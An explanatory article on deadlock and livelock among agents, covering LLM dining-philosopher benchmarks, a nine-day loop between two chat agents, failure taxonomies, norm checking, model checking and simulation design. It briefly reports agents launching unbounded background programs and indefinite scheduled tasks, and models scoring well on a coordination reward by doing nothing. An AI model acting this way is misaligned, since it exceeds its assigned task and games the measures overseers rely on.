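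In one version all the philosophers move at once, and in the other they take turns. Hasan and BusiReddyGari ran each condition 20 or 30 times and added a player that chooses its actions at random. These are the results for five philosophers in the June 2026 revision:

| Player in all five seats | Deadlocks, moving at once | Deadlocks, taking turns | Group meals per timestep, moving at once |
|---|---|---|---|
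| Random choice | 13.3% | 0% | 0.303 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.446 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.437 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% | 0.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.146 |

When everyone moved at once, all five models deadlocked more often than random players. For GPT-5.2 the difference could easily be chance, since it deadlocked in 5 of 20 runs and random players did in 4 of 30. With so few runs, GPT-5.2's 25% result is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 11% and 47%. The other four models clearly did worse than random players.

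Random players rarely all do the same thing, and they often put chopsticks down for no reason, which helps them avoid deadlock. But GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 all ate more per timestep than the random players, so the deadlock rates alone make these models look worse than they are.

Language models usually choose with some randomness, so Lehmann and Rabin's theorem about identical deterministic philosophers doesn't strictly apply to them. But a small amount of randomness makes little difference. If each of five philosophers independently has a 98% chance of reaching left, the chance that all five do is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. The first version of the DPBench paper called this convergent reasoning, meaning that the agents separately arrive at the same sensible plan, which fails because they all follow it.

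That first version also reported deadlock rates of 95% to 100% in some conditions. The revision leaves out three-player tables. Even random players deadlocked at those tables about 60% of the time, so a high rate there was poor evidence about a model.

Taking turns eliminated deadlock for three of the five models, although it doesn't help the philosophers in Lehmann and Rabin's proof. It can help in DPBench because a philosopher sees both chopsticks at the start of its turn, so it can respond to what a neighbour has just done.

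Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 12 of its 20 runs in which agents took turns. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to excessive waiting. With their prompt and settings, Claude and, to a lesser extent, Grok tended to wait by default, often enough to use up the run. DPBench counts timeouts as deadlocks, so a run in which every agent keeps waiting gets the same label as one in which every agent holds one chopstick and needs another.

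By the definition used for cars and robots, the table of waiting philosophers is in deadlock only if each is waiting for another to move. A philosopher that would also have waited at an empty table is just idle, and the deadlock rate doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Hasan and BusiReddyGari don't regard the result as a sign of weaker reasoning. They think a prompt discouraging waiting would probably lower the rate, which is plausible but untested.

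### What got the philosophers unstuck

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that deadlocked most, changing one thing at a time while all philosophers moved simultaneously.

| Condition | Deadlocks | Group meals per timestep |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 90% | 0.146 |
| Rules only, with no stated goal | 100% | 0 |
| Predict what the neighbours will do | 5% | 0.585 |
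| Sometimes wait a turn or two before reaching | 0% | 0.275 |
| Even numbers reach right first, odd numbers left | 0% | 0.733 |
| Memory of the last three timesteps | 85% | 0.146 |
| Memory of the last five timesteps | 90% | 0.272 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.532 |
| Ten philosophers | 10% | 1.111 |

The even-and-odd instruction is the old solution of dividing the philosophers into two groups that reach first to opposite sides. The model followed it so consistently that every run averaged the equivalent of 22 meals in 30 timesteps. But the meals were shared less evenly than in any other condition. A designer who looked only at deadlocks and total meals would have missed that some philosophers ate much less than others, which is a step towards starvation.

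Telling philosophers to sometimes wait also prevented deadlock, but they ate fewer than half as many meals. This instruction relies on the model to behave randomly without a random number generator, and in these 20 runs the model varied its timing enough for it to work.

Memory made no detectable difference, which fits the symmetry argument.

The difference between one round of messages and three is more surprising. Judging by the published prompts, philosophers in the single-round condition send each message with their move, so their neighbours read it only after moving themselves. In the other conditions, they exchange plans before moving. The conditions therefore differ in timing as well as in the number of messages, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Llama 4 Maverick did no better with one round either. Its deadlock rate went from 76.7% to 93.3%, a rise that could be chance.

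Messages also did not reduce failures in CooperBench, a test in which pairs of coding agents share programming work, though they did reduce conflicts between the agents' edits. The pairs used up to 20% of their budget on messages. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two agents succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent doing both tasks. CooperBench attributes 42% of the failures to breakdowns in expectation, 32% to breakdowns in commitment and 26% to breakdowns in communication.

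The better result with ten philosophers comes partly from the structure of the puzzle. Neighbours share only one chopstick, so the only possible cycle in the wait-for graph goes all the way round the table, and a deadlock requires every philosopher to hold one chopstick at the same moment. This is harder with ten, whoever is playing. The deadlock rate fell from 13.3% to 0% for random players and from 76.7% to 16.7% for Llama.

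Coincidence alone doesn't explain the size of Gemini's improvement, though. Ten philosophers who each had a 98% chance of reaching left would still all do so 82% of the time. The model may act differently when its instructions mention ten philosophers, but the results don't show why. They also don't justify adding agents to a real system to prevent deadlock.

### Protocol or model

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, rather than the model's capability, determines whether a model coordinates or deadlocks. The claim about the protocol is well supported. The same model went from 27 deadlocks in 30 runs to none in 20 when the philosophers had three rounds of messages or a rule about which side to try first. Those differences are far too large to be chance.

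The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow, because deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% when the protocol stayed fixed and the model changed, and the uncertainty ranges for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash don't overlap. In the version with turns, GPT-5.2 never deadlocked and Claude Opus 4.5 usually deadlocked. The changes to prompts, memory and the number of message rounds were tested only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it is unclear how much they would help a model that waits too long instead of grabbing too soon. Newer models have since replaced all five.

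Hasan and BusiReddyGari included some of the successors in a later experiment, reported in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (2026). Each philosopher had five turns, in an order shuffled every round. Picking up each chopstick took a turn, as did eating, so a meal took at least three turns. They ran each model 30 times with five philosophers. The table shows their throughput measure converted into meals per run.

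| Model | Deadlocks | Meals per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 0.5 |

Newer models still deadlock even when they take turns. One reason may be that each philosopher sees so little. If its right chopstick is taken and its left one is free, it can't tell whether it would be the second philosopher to pick one up or the fifth, which would complete the deadlock.

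These figures are not directly comparable with DPBench's, so they don't show that Claude has improved or that GPT has got worse. The actions are different, the runs are shorter, and a deadlock here means only that every philosopher holds exactly one chopstick. The instructions are for each philosopher to eat as many meals as possible, whereas DPBench's were to coordinate and share fairly. There is also no random player for comparison. But the model clearly matters, because rates again ranged widely among models that all faced the same protocol.

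In the most instructive result, Mistral-Small avoided deadlock in five runs out of six but never ate a meal. Hasan and BusiReddyGari gave one point for avoiding deadlock and at most half a point for meals, with small deductions for unequal shares and for turns spent thinking. Mistral-Small averaged 0.827, almost as much as Claude Opus 4.7, which averaged 0.866. In a smaller experiment, a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored a perfect 1.0 because the software couldn't read any of its outputs as actions, so no agent picked up a chopstick.

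Any norm that only prohibits actions has this weakness, because an agent can comply by doing nothing. The weakness also matters for training. Hasan and BusiReddyGari trained Qwen3-14B on this score, and the trained model ate less than the original and deadlocked slightly more. They did only one training run and don't claim that the score caused the decline.

In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, models differed in how they typically failed, and the arrangement of the agents also affected the failures. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests that the arrangement alone could be used to predict the likely type of failure. If all the agents confer with one another for a fixed number of rounds, they may reach agreement by dropping a correct minority view. If each agent passes its work to the next, later agents may build on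 evidence that nobody checked. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it comes from a small experiment and concerns wrong answers more than stalls.

### Two agents that kept talking

*Agents of Chaos* describes a well-documented loop between agents and a false alarm. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts and could write to each other on the chat service Discord. In the false alarm, two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut one down. The agents were not in an infinite loop, because, as later emerged, a user had been stepping in every few messages to get them to write more. Shapira and colleagues call the owner's response an overreaction.

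They then tried to produce a real one. Four attempts involved an agent called Ash, and the last two also involved Flux. Both agents ran on the model Kimi K2.5.

- A researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes, declared the files stable and stopped.
- Ash then had to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. It started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete.
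- The researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux took its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and posted its source code to compare the two. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes. Ash had diagnosed the problem correctly but did not intervene.
- Finally, the researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They were still going after at least nine days and about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of words that language models process.

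The last instruction is a stronger form of "always reply", because a follow-up question invites an answer. Both agents complied fully, and neither had a rule for when to stop. The correction about the user who stepped in applies to the accidental episode, not this one. But this loop was set up deliberately, so it shows that such instructions can keep two agents busy for days, not that agents often fall into loops by themselves.

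The loop also used few tokens. Sixty thousand over nine days is fewer than 7,000 a day, or perhaps ten pages of text. A greater worry is that Flux scheduled a task to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely, which could have restarted the exchange after a pause.

Whether to call the conversation a livelock depends on whose goals count. The agents made no progress on anything their owner wanted, but they designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as a reusable skill. An alarm triggered by repeated text or a lack of new files would probably not have gone off.

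The same agents also showed the opposite tendency. Shapira and colleagues had expected them to use timers and scheduled tasks to pursue goals by themselves. Instead, they usually asked their human operators for detailed instructions, and Ash did so even after being told to act autonomously. Unreliable timers may explain some of this, but the pattern continued after they were repaired. Asking a person for instructions causes some delay, but two agents that both follow the rule "ask before acting" can stall, each waiting for the other.

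### How common loops are in recorded runs

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to count such failures in ordinary tasks. Its dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven software frameworks for running groups of agents. Its classification of failures, called MAST, is based on a close analysis of 150 traces. Agents needlessly repeated completed steps in 15.7% of the recorded failures and failed to recognise when to stop in 12.4%.

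Together, the two categories make up 28% of failures, not of runs, so this isn't the rate of livelock. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026), which uses the same classification as a checklist, lists both categories under single-agent execution and lists misalignment between agents separately. An agent that runs the same search three times falls into the first category even if no other agent is involved.

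Repetition isn't always a failure either. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies MAST to newer models and finds that repeated steps are again the most common problem, with 86 instances for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of its successful runs and only 59% of its failed ones, so repetition may simply be part of exploring a problem. The paper also gives a percentage for each category, but these percentages match the original MAST figures and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

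*Maat* (2026) warns that the percentages have changed between revisions of the MAST paper, so older articles may quote different ones. The data are also ageing. *ToMAS* (2026) reports that the public collection still held 1,642 traces in August 2026, from model families such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama. The labels are uncertain too, because several language models disagreed about the causes when *MAESTRO* had them judge the same failed runs. Differences of a few percentage points between categories therefore mean little.

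The closest evidence for agents in the position of the two robots in the passage is an older experiment. *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded* (2024) tested whether language models could steer several agents across a grid without collisions. The models had no trouble with the rule that an agent may move only to an adjacent cell, but in 77% of the failures the agents began to oscillate in one area of the map. Nearly all the other failures were excessively long detours. Current models might do much better.

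Two other taxonomies date from October 2026. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication failures that arise as agents deliberate over several rounds. It examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same failures occur in discussions that reach the right answer.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that keep their information private, as agents from different companies would. It argues that step repetition, as MAST defines it, requires a shared process and does not arise when each agent has its own context. That may be true of MAST's category, but agents with separate contexts can still loop. Ash and Flux each had their own memory and instructions, and they kept each other in a loop for nine days.

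## What can be found by analysing the rules without running them

Multiplying two numbers was enough to predict the price of the book about flies, without simulating either seller. Larger sets of rules need a program to analyse them. Some programs compare the norms with one another, while others examine every joint state the agents can reach.

### Checking norms for conflicts

Before a program can check norms, somebody has to write them in a formal language. Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo introduced one in 2008, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, or AOPL. Two sample rules show the format, in which ¬ means "not" and "obl" marks an obligation:

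- `¬permitted(authorize_comm(C,M)) if observer(C)` prohibits a military observer from authorising a mission. It comes from Inclezan's *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies* (2023).
- `obl(¬collect(silver)) if ¬has_ore(gold)` obliges a mining robot not to collect silver until it has gold. It comes from Glaze and Inclezan's *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025), which describes a simulator built on AOPL.

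Rules can be strict, like these two, or apply only "normally", which allows exceptions. The author can also give one "normally" rule priority over another.

A logic solver computes answer sets from the rules and a description of one state. Roughly, an answer set is a collection of conclusions that follow from the rules and don't contradict each other. A policy is consistent if every state has at least one answer set, and categorical if every state has exactly one.

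Inclezan illustrates this with an example from Gelfond and Lobo. A military officer may not command a mission that he or she authorised, but a colonel may. The result for a colonel who authorised the mission depends on how the author writes the two rules:

| Form of the two rules | Answer sets | Consistent? | Categorical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | none | no | no |
| Both "normally", no priority | two, one permitting and one prohibiting | yes | no |
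| Both "normally", colonel's rule has priority | one, permitting | yes | yes |

These definitions don't cover a clash between an obligation and a prohibition. Suppose another rule obliges officers to command a mission when a superior orders it. An officer who authorised the mission and then receives the order is both obliged to command it and prohibited from doing so. The solver still finds an answer set, because AOPL doesn't treat "obliged" and "not permitted" as opposites. Inclezan adds a separate check for such clashes and ranks them as the most urgent of three kinds. The check identifies the two statements in their original wording, so the policy's author can decide which to change.

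The norms for the two robots in the passage pass all these checks. In AOPL, Norm 1 prohibits moving into an occupied cell, and Norm 2 obliges a robot whose lane is blocked to move into the cell beside it. Both norms are strict and neither contradicts itself, so every joint state has exactly one answer set. They could clash only if the cells in front of a robot and beside it were both occupied, which is impossible with only two robots.

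With a third robot they can clash. The check would find this and show the author that Norm 2 needs the words "if that cell is free". It would also give Inclezan's least urgent warning, because no rule explicitly permits the sidestep that Norm 2 requires. Adding a rule that permits robots to enter free cells would remove this warning.

However, none of these checks reveals the livelock, because they consider each state separately and the livelock arises from how one state leads to the next. In both joint states of the loop, each robot has one obligation and no rule prohibits it from complying.

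The examples in this literature also tend to have only one agent. Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, write traffic norms for a self-driving car, such as stopping for pedestrians and not moving while a school bus is stopped. Their simplified city has no second agent that follows the same norms.

### Laws that let every agent arrive

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) ask whether agents that obey the rules can still get where they need to go. They define a social law as a set of restrictions, each specifying an action and the conditions under which agents may not take it. The designer also chooses focal states, the states an agent may need to travel between, such as the two ends of a passage.

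A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is certain to reach any other focal state, whatever the other law-abiding agents do.

Shoham and Tennenholtz represent the other agents by letting each action have several possible results. For example, turning left at a junction may succeed or end in a collision. A stricter law makes planning easier by ruling out some of these results, but it also takes away some of the agent's own actions, so the designer has to balance the two.

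Norm 1 alone is not a useful law. Whatever robot A plans, robot B might keep stepping in front of A without entering an occupied cell. A law requiring every robot to keep right isn't useful either, because a robot could park in the right-hand lane and block the one behind it.

If the law also requires robots to keep moving and to change lanes at each end, all the robots circulate through the ten cells in the same direction, and each can reach any other cell within nine steps. This law is useful, but a robot heading for the cell just behind it has to go almost all the way round.

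Shoham and Tennenholtz's simplest traffic law does the same on a square grid, where a single winding loop passes through every cell. They also design a faster law, with a network of one-way lanes, first-come-first-served junctions and special rules for the blocks between the lanes. With this law, on a grid with *n* rows and far fewer robots than rows, a trip that would take a lone robot *t* steps takes at most about *t* + 2*n*. They explain that simpler rules, such as giving way to a robot from the right, quickly lead to deadlocks, as happens with the four cars at an unsigned crossing.

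Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the general problem of finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states an agent can be in. A program can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

The proof shows that anyone who could always find useful laws quickly could also solve a famous logic puzzle quickly. The puzzle is to choose true or false for each letter in a list of conditions, such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false", so that all the conditions hold.

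Shoham and Tennenholtz turn this puzzle into a question about laws by making each condition a step on an agent's route. In this example, the agent can take the step with the action "x", "y" or "not z". Each action works only if the law prohibits its opposite, so "x" works only if "not x" is prohibited. A law that lets the agent complete the route therefore amounts to a solution to the puzzle, with each letter set to true or false.

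A designer needs to find a law only once, before deployment, which makes the difficulty less discouraging. The problem also becomes tractable if an agent's state divides into a few simple components, such as location and arm position, and only a few laws affect each component.

A bigger limitation is the assumption that every agent obeys the law. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open how vulnerable such a system is to rogue agents. A useful law guarantees only that a successful plan exists, so each robot's programmer still has to find it.

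### Searching every joint state

Model checking tests what agents with particular programs will do. MIT's *Notes for 6.826 lecture 2* recommend modelling a system as a single global state that changes in indivisible steps, which for a group of agents is the joint state. A basic model checker works like this:

1. Start with every joint state in which a run can begin.
2. Work out every joint state that could come next, allowing for random choices and for each order in which the agents might act.
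3. Add any new joint states to the list, and repeat until there are none.
4. Look for a joint state that violates a safety property, a joint state with no way out before the agents have arrived, or a cycle in which nobody makes progress.
5. Return the path from the start to the fault as a counterexample.

For the sidestepping robots, the search is small enough to do by hand. These are the results for all 90 joint states if the robots move simultaneously:

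| Starting positions | Joint states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Different lanes | 50 | they pass |
| Same lane, driving away from each other | 20 | they leave |
| Same lane, face to face or two empty cells apart | 12 | livelock |
| Same lane, one or three empty cells apart | 8 | collision |

A counterexample that shows the livelock starts with A in row 1 and B in row 4 of the west lane. A drives to row 2 and B to row 3. Both then step into the east lane and back into the west lane, which completes the cycle.

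The collisions are a separate fault. When one empty cell separates the robots, both drive into it. It would help if they treated a cell as occupied when another robot is about to enter it, but they would need better sensors or a radio, because their current sensors can't detect a robot two cells away. An engineer who started every test with the robots face to face would find the livelock but not the collisions.

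This method becomes impractical when there are too many joint states. If the passage were one row longer, it would have 12 cells, and two robots could occupy them in 12 × 11 = 132 ways. Ten robots on a grid of 100 cells have 100 × 99 × … × 91 possible placements, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁹. A computer that checked a billion of these per second would take about 2,000 years.

If the robots are interchangeable, the checker can ignore which robot is in which cell. This divides the number of joint states by about 3.6 million and reduces the time to about five hours. But robots with different destinations are not interchangeable, and any memory they have increases the count. For example, giving each robot a timer with ten possible values multiplies the count by ten billion.

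### Amazon's 35-step bug

Checking a simplified design instead of the finished program can keep the search manageable. Engineers at Amazon Web Services have done this since 2011 using TLA+, Leslie Lamport's specification language.

Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2014), in *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services*, report a design bug that could make the database DynamoDB lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recoveries overlapped with other processing. The bug took at least 35 steps to reach, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed it.

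Random testing would probably have missed it too. If a test had an even chance of going the right way at each of 35 steps, about one run in 34 billion would reach the bug. Real systems don't behave like coin tosses, but the calculation shows why running more tests is a poor way to find such a long sequence.

According to the TLA+ Foundation's *Industrial Use of TLA⁺*, the Amazon engineers wrote that formal methods find design bugs that no other technique they know of can find. The engineers were describing their own work, and the foundation promotes the language, so both had reasons to emphasise successes. But a counterexample is good evidence, because an engineer can trace it through the design and check whether the fault is real.

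Newcombe and colleagues also describe a problem they could not catch with their specifications. If a server briefly slows down, its clients may give up waiting and resend their requests, which adds to the load and slows the server further. The system still makes progress, so it is not in deadlock or livelock, but it is too slow to be useful. They knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that a tool could predict this. The queue of Waymo cars waiting for remote workers was a similar problem, since each car would eventually have got an answer.

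A model checker also can't find faults in anything the model leaves out. The TLA+ Foundation page gives an example from Intel. In the areas that engineers had formally checked early, only one bug of a certain kind turned up in the finished chips. It got through because somebody had accepted an unfounded claim that the logic involved would never interact with particular protocols.

### Endless loops in agent code

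For language-model agents, some of the rules are in the software around the model, and a program can analyse that software without running it. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a tool that translates code written for eight common agent frameworks into a shared format and graphs which operations can lead to which. IAL-Scan then searches the graph for cycles that repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to stored text, without a reliable limit.

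The limit has to apply to the whole cycle. A cap on one agent's turns doesn't help if another part of the program keeps restarting that agent. An exit that depends on the model isn't a limit either, because the model may never trigger it. An assistant published by NVIDIA, for example, responded to an empty answer by asking the model for "a real output" and trying again, with no limit on the number of attempts. A model that kept returning nothing could have kept the program running indefinitely.

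Hou and colleagues applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 public projects. The graph search produced 340 candidates, which a language model narrowed to 74. Two of the researchers then reviewed the code and confirmed that 68 of these, in 47 projects, were cycles without an effective limit. Confirmation did not require seeing a cycle run forever. Fourteen of the 68 were conversations between several agents with no limit on turns, much like two agents that must reply to every message. Many of the others involved retries or repeated tool calls.

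The tool's precision, the share of its reports that were confirmed, was 91.9%. This doesn't measure how many loops it missed. To look for missed loops, Hou and colleagues ran two other methods, both based on language models, on the 264 projects that had produced the 340 candidates, and found seven failures that IAL-Scan had missed. They didn't run these methods on the other 6,285 projects, so the true number of affected projects could be much higher than 47.

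The results also vary between runs. The graph search produced the same 340 candidates in each of three runs, but the language model filtered them differently each time, so the final reports included 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

IAL-Scan does not cover lack of progress that isn't visible in the code alone. Suppose two agents both follow the norm "ask before acting", and their software stops them after 20 turns. The tool would not report this loop, because it has a firm limit. The agents would still use all 20 turns asking questions. The tool also couldn't have found the instruction that kept Ash and Flux talking for nine days, because a researcher gave it in a chat message.

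### When analysis is enough

Analysis is enough when the designer knows every agent's rules, the agents act in distinct steps, and the joint states are few enough to search or regular enough for a proof. The two robots in the passage meet these conditions. Once someone has checked the 90 joint states, simulating the robots under the same rules can't reveal anything new about whether they pass each other.

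When there are too many joint states to check, engineers often check a smaller version of the system. This reveals a fault only if the fault also occurs in the smaller version. For example, four cars that each give way to the right can deadlock at a crossing where three cannot. A simulation can include the full number of agents, but it covers only a tiny fraction of their possible runs.

Continuous motion is also difficult to analyse, because robots that can be anywhere on a floor have infinitely many joint states. Dividing the floor into cells makes the number finite but can remove details that matter. In Siebinga's simulations, starting each pedestrian 10 centimetres off centre prevented repeated side changes. A model with half-metre cells could treat those pedestrians as starting in the middle. Mathematicians can sometimes prove results about continuous motion directly, as van den Berg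 and colleagues did for their half-share rule, but that guarantee covered only two robots.

Agents with learned behaviour may have no explicit rules to analyse, but a model checker can assume that a language model might take any available action. For the dining philosophers, this would show that deadlock is possible whichever language model is used, but not how often it happens. Hasan and BusiReddyGari had to run the models to learn that some deadlock far more often than others.

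Analysis is hardest when a partner's rules are unknown. Every deterministic program can be blocked by some partner, so the checker has to assume something about how the partner behaves, and its result applies only to partners that fit the assumption. A simulation can run the other maker's software without anyone knowing its rules, but it tests only the encounters someone thought to include.

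## Building a simulation that can expose the failure

To simulate agents, an engineer runs their programs together in a model of their surroundings and records what happens. Balke and colleagues contrast this approach with equations about the average agent, which they expect to work less well as the agents and their interactions become more complex. For example, two robots that get past each other in the passage have the same average row at every step as two that sidestep forever, so an equation for the average would not show the livelock.

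A simulation can also miss the failure if one of its parts prevents it. Those parts are the environment, agents, scheduler, starting positions, mix of partners, random seed and stopping rule, and an engineer has to choose each one.

### The parts

The environment determines where agents can be, what they can sense and what their actions do. For the passage, it can be a graph with ten points, one for each cell, and 13 links between neighbouring cells. *GAMMS* (Patil, Dion and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that treats whole street networks this way, with more than a thousand points, on an ordinary computer. The paper describes a trade-off between detail and scale. Programs that work in a simulator with realistic physics and sensors tend to work on real robots, but such simulators need expensive hardware and slow down as robots are added. Simple simulators can run many more agents,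 but their results may differ from reality. The ten-cell graph is enough to find a standoff caused by the norms, but finding one caused by a misjudged position also requires simulating sensor errors.

The environment also needs a rule for what happens when two agents enter the same cell. To find faults, it should stop the run and report a collision. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents push each other instead. If two agents move into an empty cell, one chosen at random stays there and the other ends up in a neighbouring cell. An agent that moves into a cell occupied by a stationary agent pushes that agent out. Colliding carries a penalty, and the rule suits the paper's purpose of testing whether a newcomer can learn a community's unwritten norms. But in the passage, the rule could push one robot into the other lane and let the two pass, when real robots would have crashed.

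The simulated agents should run the same program that will be deployed. A simplified copy may lack a timer or some memory, and a timer or memory can create a loop or end one.

Starting times matter as well as starting positions. Suppose an engineer always puts A in row 1 and B in row 5 at the same moment. The robots pass if they are in different lanes and collide in row 3 if they are in the same lane. The livelock never appears, however many times the engineer repeats the test, because it needs an even number of empty cells between the robots. Letting B enter one step after A produces it.

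The mix of partners matters as much. The table covers the four norms discussed so far and shows what happens when A, heading north, and B, heading south, meet face to face in the west lane and move at the same time.

| A's norm | B sidesteps | B waits | B keeps right | B keeps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sidestep | livelock | pass | pass | pass |
| Wait | pass | deadlock | deadlock | pass |
| Keep right | pass | pass | pass | deadlock |
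| Keep left | pass | deadlock | deadlock | pass |

A sidestepping robot gets past every type of robot except its own, so its maker would miss the fault by testing it only against competitors' robots. A keep-right robot passes its own kind but gets stuck with others, so testing it only against copies of itself would miss the fault. If the robots meet in the east lane instead, all four results for a waiting robot and one that keeps to a side are reversed, so testing each pair only once would miss some of the deadlocks.

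The random seed is the number a computer uses to generate random choices, such as sensor errors or starting positions. The same seed gives the same choices, so an engineer can repeat a run that failed. Li and colleagues give each norm a base seed and add 1, 2, 3 and so on for successive tests.

The stopping rule limits the length of a run. In the passage, 90 steps are enough for robots without memory that move simultaneously, because there are only 90 joint states. For most systems nobody can calculate how many steps are enough, so a run that reaches the limit should count as undecided, though DPBench counted such runs as deadlocks.

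### The main loop and two detectors

This pseudocode runs one simulation. It checks for a repeated joint state and also keeps a progress timer for each agent.

```
run(environment, agents, start, scheduler, seed, step_limit, patience):
    state = environment.set_up(agents, start, seed)
    trace = [state]
    seen = {}                  # joint state -> step at which it occurred
    best = {}                  # agent -> shortest distance to its goal so far
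    last_gain = {}             # agent -> step at which it last got closer

    for step in 0 .. step_limit:
        if environment.collision(state):  return "collision", trace
        if every agent has arrived:       return "all arrived", trace

        # Detector 1: repeated joint state
        key = (positions, memories, timers, undelivered messages,
               state of the scheduler, state of the random generator)
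        if key in seen:  return "endless cycle", seen[key], step, trace
        seen[key] = step

        # Detector 2: progress timer
        for agent in agents that have not arrived:
            d = distance from agent to its goal
            if agent not in best or d < best[agent]:
                best[agent] = d
                last_gain[agent] = step
            else if step - last_gain[agent] >= patience:
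                flag(agent, step)         # a suspicion; the run goes on

        # All agents whose turn it is decide before any of them moves
        movers = scheduler.next(state)
        actions = {}
        for agent in movers:
            actions[agent] = agent.decide(environment.observe(agent, state))
        state = environment.apply(state, actions)
        trace.append(observations, applied norms, actions, state)

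    return "undecided", trace
```

If a joint state repeats in a deterministic run, the run will cycle forever. In the passage, such a cycle is always a failure, because robots leave when they arrive, so any robot still in the cycle will never arrive. The program also returns the steps at which the cycle begins and ends, which show whether any robot moved during it. If none did, the robots are at a standstill. Otherwise, they are in a livelock.

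Randomness makes this detector less useful. Each random choice changes the generator's internal state, so a key that includes that state will almost never repeat. If an engineer leaves it out, a repeat no longer proves an endless cycle. Positions on a continuous floor cause a similar problem because they rarely match to the last decimal place. Rounding them produces matches, but two states that look the same after rounding can still develop differently.

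The progress timer also works in these cases, and it would have flagged the two booksellers, who never got closer to a sale. It is hard to choose how long to wait before raising a flag, because a robot behind a slow trolley can make no progress for a while even though nothing is wrong. The waiting time should be longer than the longest delay in a healthy run, which the engineer can estimate by simulating agents that are known to get through. Even then, a flag may be a false alarm, so the engineer still has to check the trace.

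### How the scheduler can hide the fault

Suppose A and B both sidestep and start face to face in the west lane, with A in row 2 and B in row 3. The table shows their positions when they move at the same time and when they take turns, with A going first.

| Step | Moving at the same time | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A west 2, B west 3 | A west 2, B west 3 |
| 1 | A east 2, B east 3 | A east 2, B west 3 |
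| 2 | A west 2, B west 3 | A east 2, B west 2 |
| 3 | (run already stopped) | A east 3, B west 2 |

When the robots move simultaneously, the state at step 2 is the same as at step 0, and the detector stops the run. When they alternate moves, they have passed each other by step 3. They would also pass from any of the other 89 joint states, whichever robot goes first. A simulation that alternates moves therefore hides both the livelock and the collisions.

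This mistake is easy to make because the simplest way to program several agents is a loop in which each one observes, decides and moves before the next one starts. The robots then take turns even if nobody intended it. The pseudocode avoids this by collecting every mover's action before it changes the state.

The choice also matters for language models. An engineer who tested DPBench's dining philosophers only with agents acting in turns would have found no deadlocks in three of the five models.

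Some faults appear under any scheduler, so a test in which robots take turns would still reveal the deadlock between two waiting robots. If no deadlock occurs, the test rules out this kind of standstill from the starting positions tested, but it provides little evidence about loops that depend on timing.

Real robots don't share a clock or take strict turns. Simulating their moves as simultaneous is a fair approximation if both robots commit before either can recognise the other's move, and simulating turns is fair if one always sees the other's move in time. Most encounters are somewhere in between. The loop between two sidestepping robots ends as soon as exactly one of them moves. If each robot independently skips a step 10% of the time, this has a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% at each step, so the loop lasts between five and six steps on average. If they skip only 1% of the time,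 it lasts about 50 steps. The robots eventually get through in both cases, so a test that records only arrivals would count either run as a success.

It is therefore worth running each encounter with simultaneous moves, with turns in both orders, and with random delays similar to those of the real machines. A failure that occurs only when moves are exactly simultaneous may be a brief nuisance in practice, but the scheduler has to produce it before the engineer can estimate how long it would last.

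### Why recorded traffic can't show mutual waiting

One shortcut is to record real traffic, replace one vehicle with the new agent and have the others repeat their recorded movements. Those movements are certain to be realistic only until the new agent does something the original vehicle did not, because the other vehicles do not react to it.

Suppose an engineer records B driving alone down the west lane, then replays the recording while A comes up the same lane. If A sidesteps when they are face to face, the recorded B drives on and they pass, so the norm appears to work and the engineer misses the livelock. If A follows the waiting norm, the recorded B drives into it, so the replay shows a collision. A real B would have stopped, and the two would have deadlocked.

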